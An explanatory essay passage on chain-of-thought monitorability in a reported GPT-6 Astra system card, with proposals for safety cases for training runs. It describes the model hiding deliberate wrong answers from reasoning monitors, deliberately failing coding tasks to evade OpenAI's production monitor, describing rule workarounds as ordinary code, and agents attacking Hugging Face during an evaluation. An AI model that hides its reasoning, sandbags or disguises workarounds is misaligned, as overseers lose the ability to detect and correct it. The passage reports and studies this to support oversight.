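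Agreement between two texts needs the most caution, because they can agree perfectly when both omit a shortcut the model took. The developer should therefore also measure agreement on cases where the model's actions show that it took a shortcut.

Detection rates can change for reasons other than hidden reasoning. After training, a model may misbehave less often or in ways that are harder to recognise. Testing it on the same kinds of planted misbehaviour reduces this problem, although a model that is told to misbehave may write about it differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

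### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several measurements of this kind and concludes that Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to reason, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about how to reason (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
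| Human working time of mathematics problems it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning, when the model has instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems before, which would inflate the third figure.

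The first two rows undercut the earlier finding that frontier models can barely control their reasoning. In that study, reinforcement learning reduced control, whereas Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly. The description may not have helped Astra answer, so this wasn't necessarily steganographic reasoning.

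In ordinary tests, most of the fall in monitorability came from short or empty chains of thought. At longer lengths, the gap between the models mostly closed, with some exceptions. On some health questions, a planted opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons that sounded independent of it. On some rigged coding tasks, Astra described workarounds as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called them ways around the rule.

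Monitors that also saw Astra's actions were much better at detecting destructive behaviour. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. Telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that saw everything still caught every attack. Actions reveal less when a model fails on purpose, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. On a set of coding tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught only 2.1% of deliberate failures when Astra was told to evade detection.

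OpenAI found no sign of steganographic reasoning. It asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on software, using problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always detected this. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, lists OpenAI's claim that Astra can't do steganography among several that seem unjustified. The test is good evidence that Astra couldn't easily do this on request, but it doesn't show what training could teach the model, or whether work on a more convenient task, such as the knapsack problem, would be easier to hide.

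A paraphraser would probably have done little to prevent the problems OpenAI measured, because paraphrasing doesn't stop a model from omitting reasoning, using euphemisms or doing computation inside the network. Separate reasoning and output models might have helped if penalties on the output had made Astra's reasoning less explicit, but OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly created no significant pressure, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control. Neither conclusion rules out spillover from penalties on the output. Control also increased alongside the ability to do more without written reasoning, which separate models wouldn't prevent.

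OpenAI's plans include trying to reverse the increase in control, monitoring the model's activations, and finding ways to train for monitorability without encouraging concealment. The last could include either protection, but OpenAI names neither. The closest existing practices are Anthropic's paraphrase tests on its models and OpenAI's separate summariser, and neither changes the reasoning model's training. Summaries can also be missing when an outside overseer needs them. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's summaries didn't reach UK AISI.

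### Safety cases for training runs

Schulz's proposal concerns whether a finished model is safe to use, but a model can also cause harm during training and testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The goal is full safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

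The guidelines would keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders, and they also cover how a company checks its own safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else has to write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected runs. If the case relied on paraphrase tests, a checkpoint that suddenly needed the exact wording of its reasoning would seem to be such a problem.

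A model keeps changing during training, so a safety case for training needs more than one measurement at the start. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In its outside assessment, Apollo Research will test the claims about training incentives and detectable reasoning, and will also examine whether strong tests can provoke subversion and whether models have attempted it during internal use. thezvi reports that OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

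Companies could more easily accept the drawbacks of either protection if they agreed to adopt it together. After the reports about Astra's architecture, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard and warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, according to Fortune. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI now wants monitorability to be the first shared check that developers must pass before building more capable systems. The proposal doesn't set a threshold. Any threshold would have to specify the length of the reasoning, because Astra looks much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when both run at medium effort, but the gap is much smaller when both write at length.
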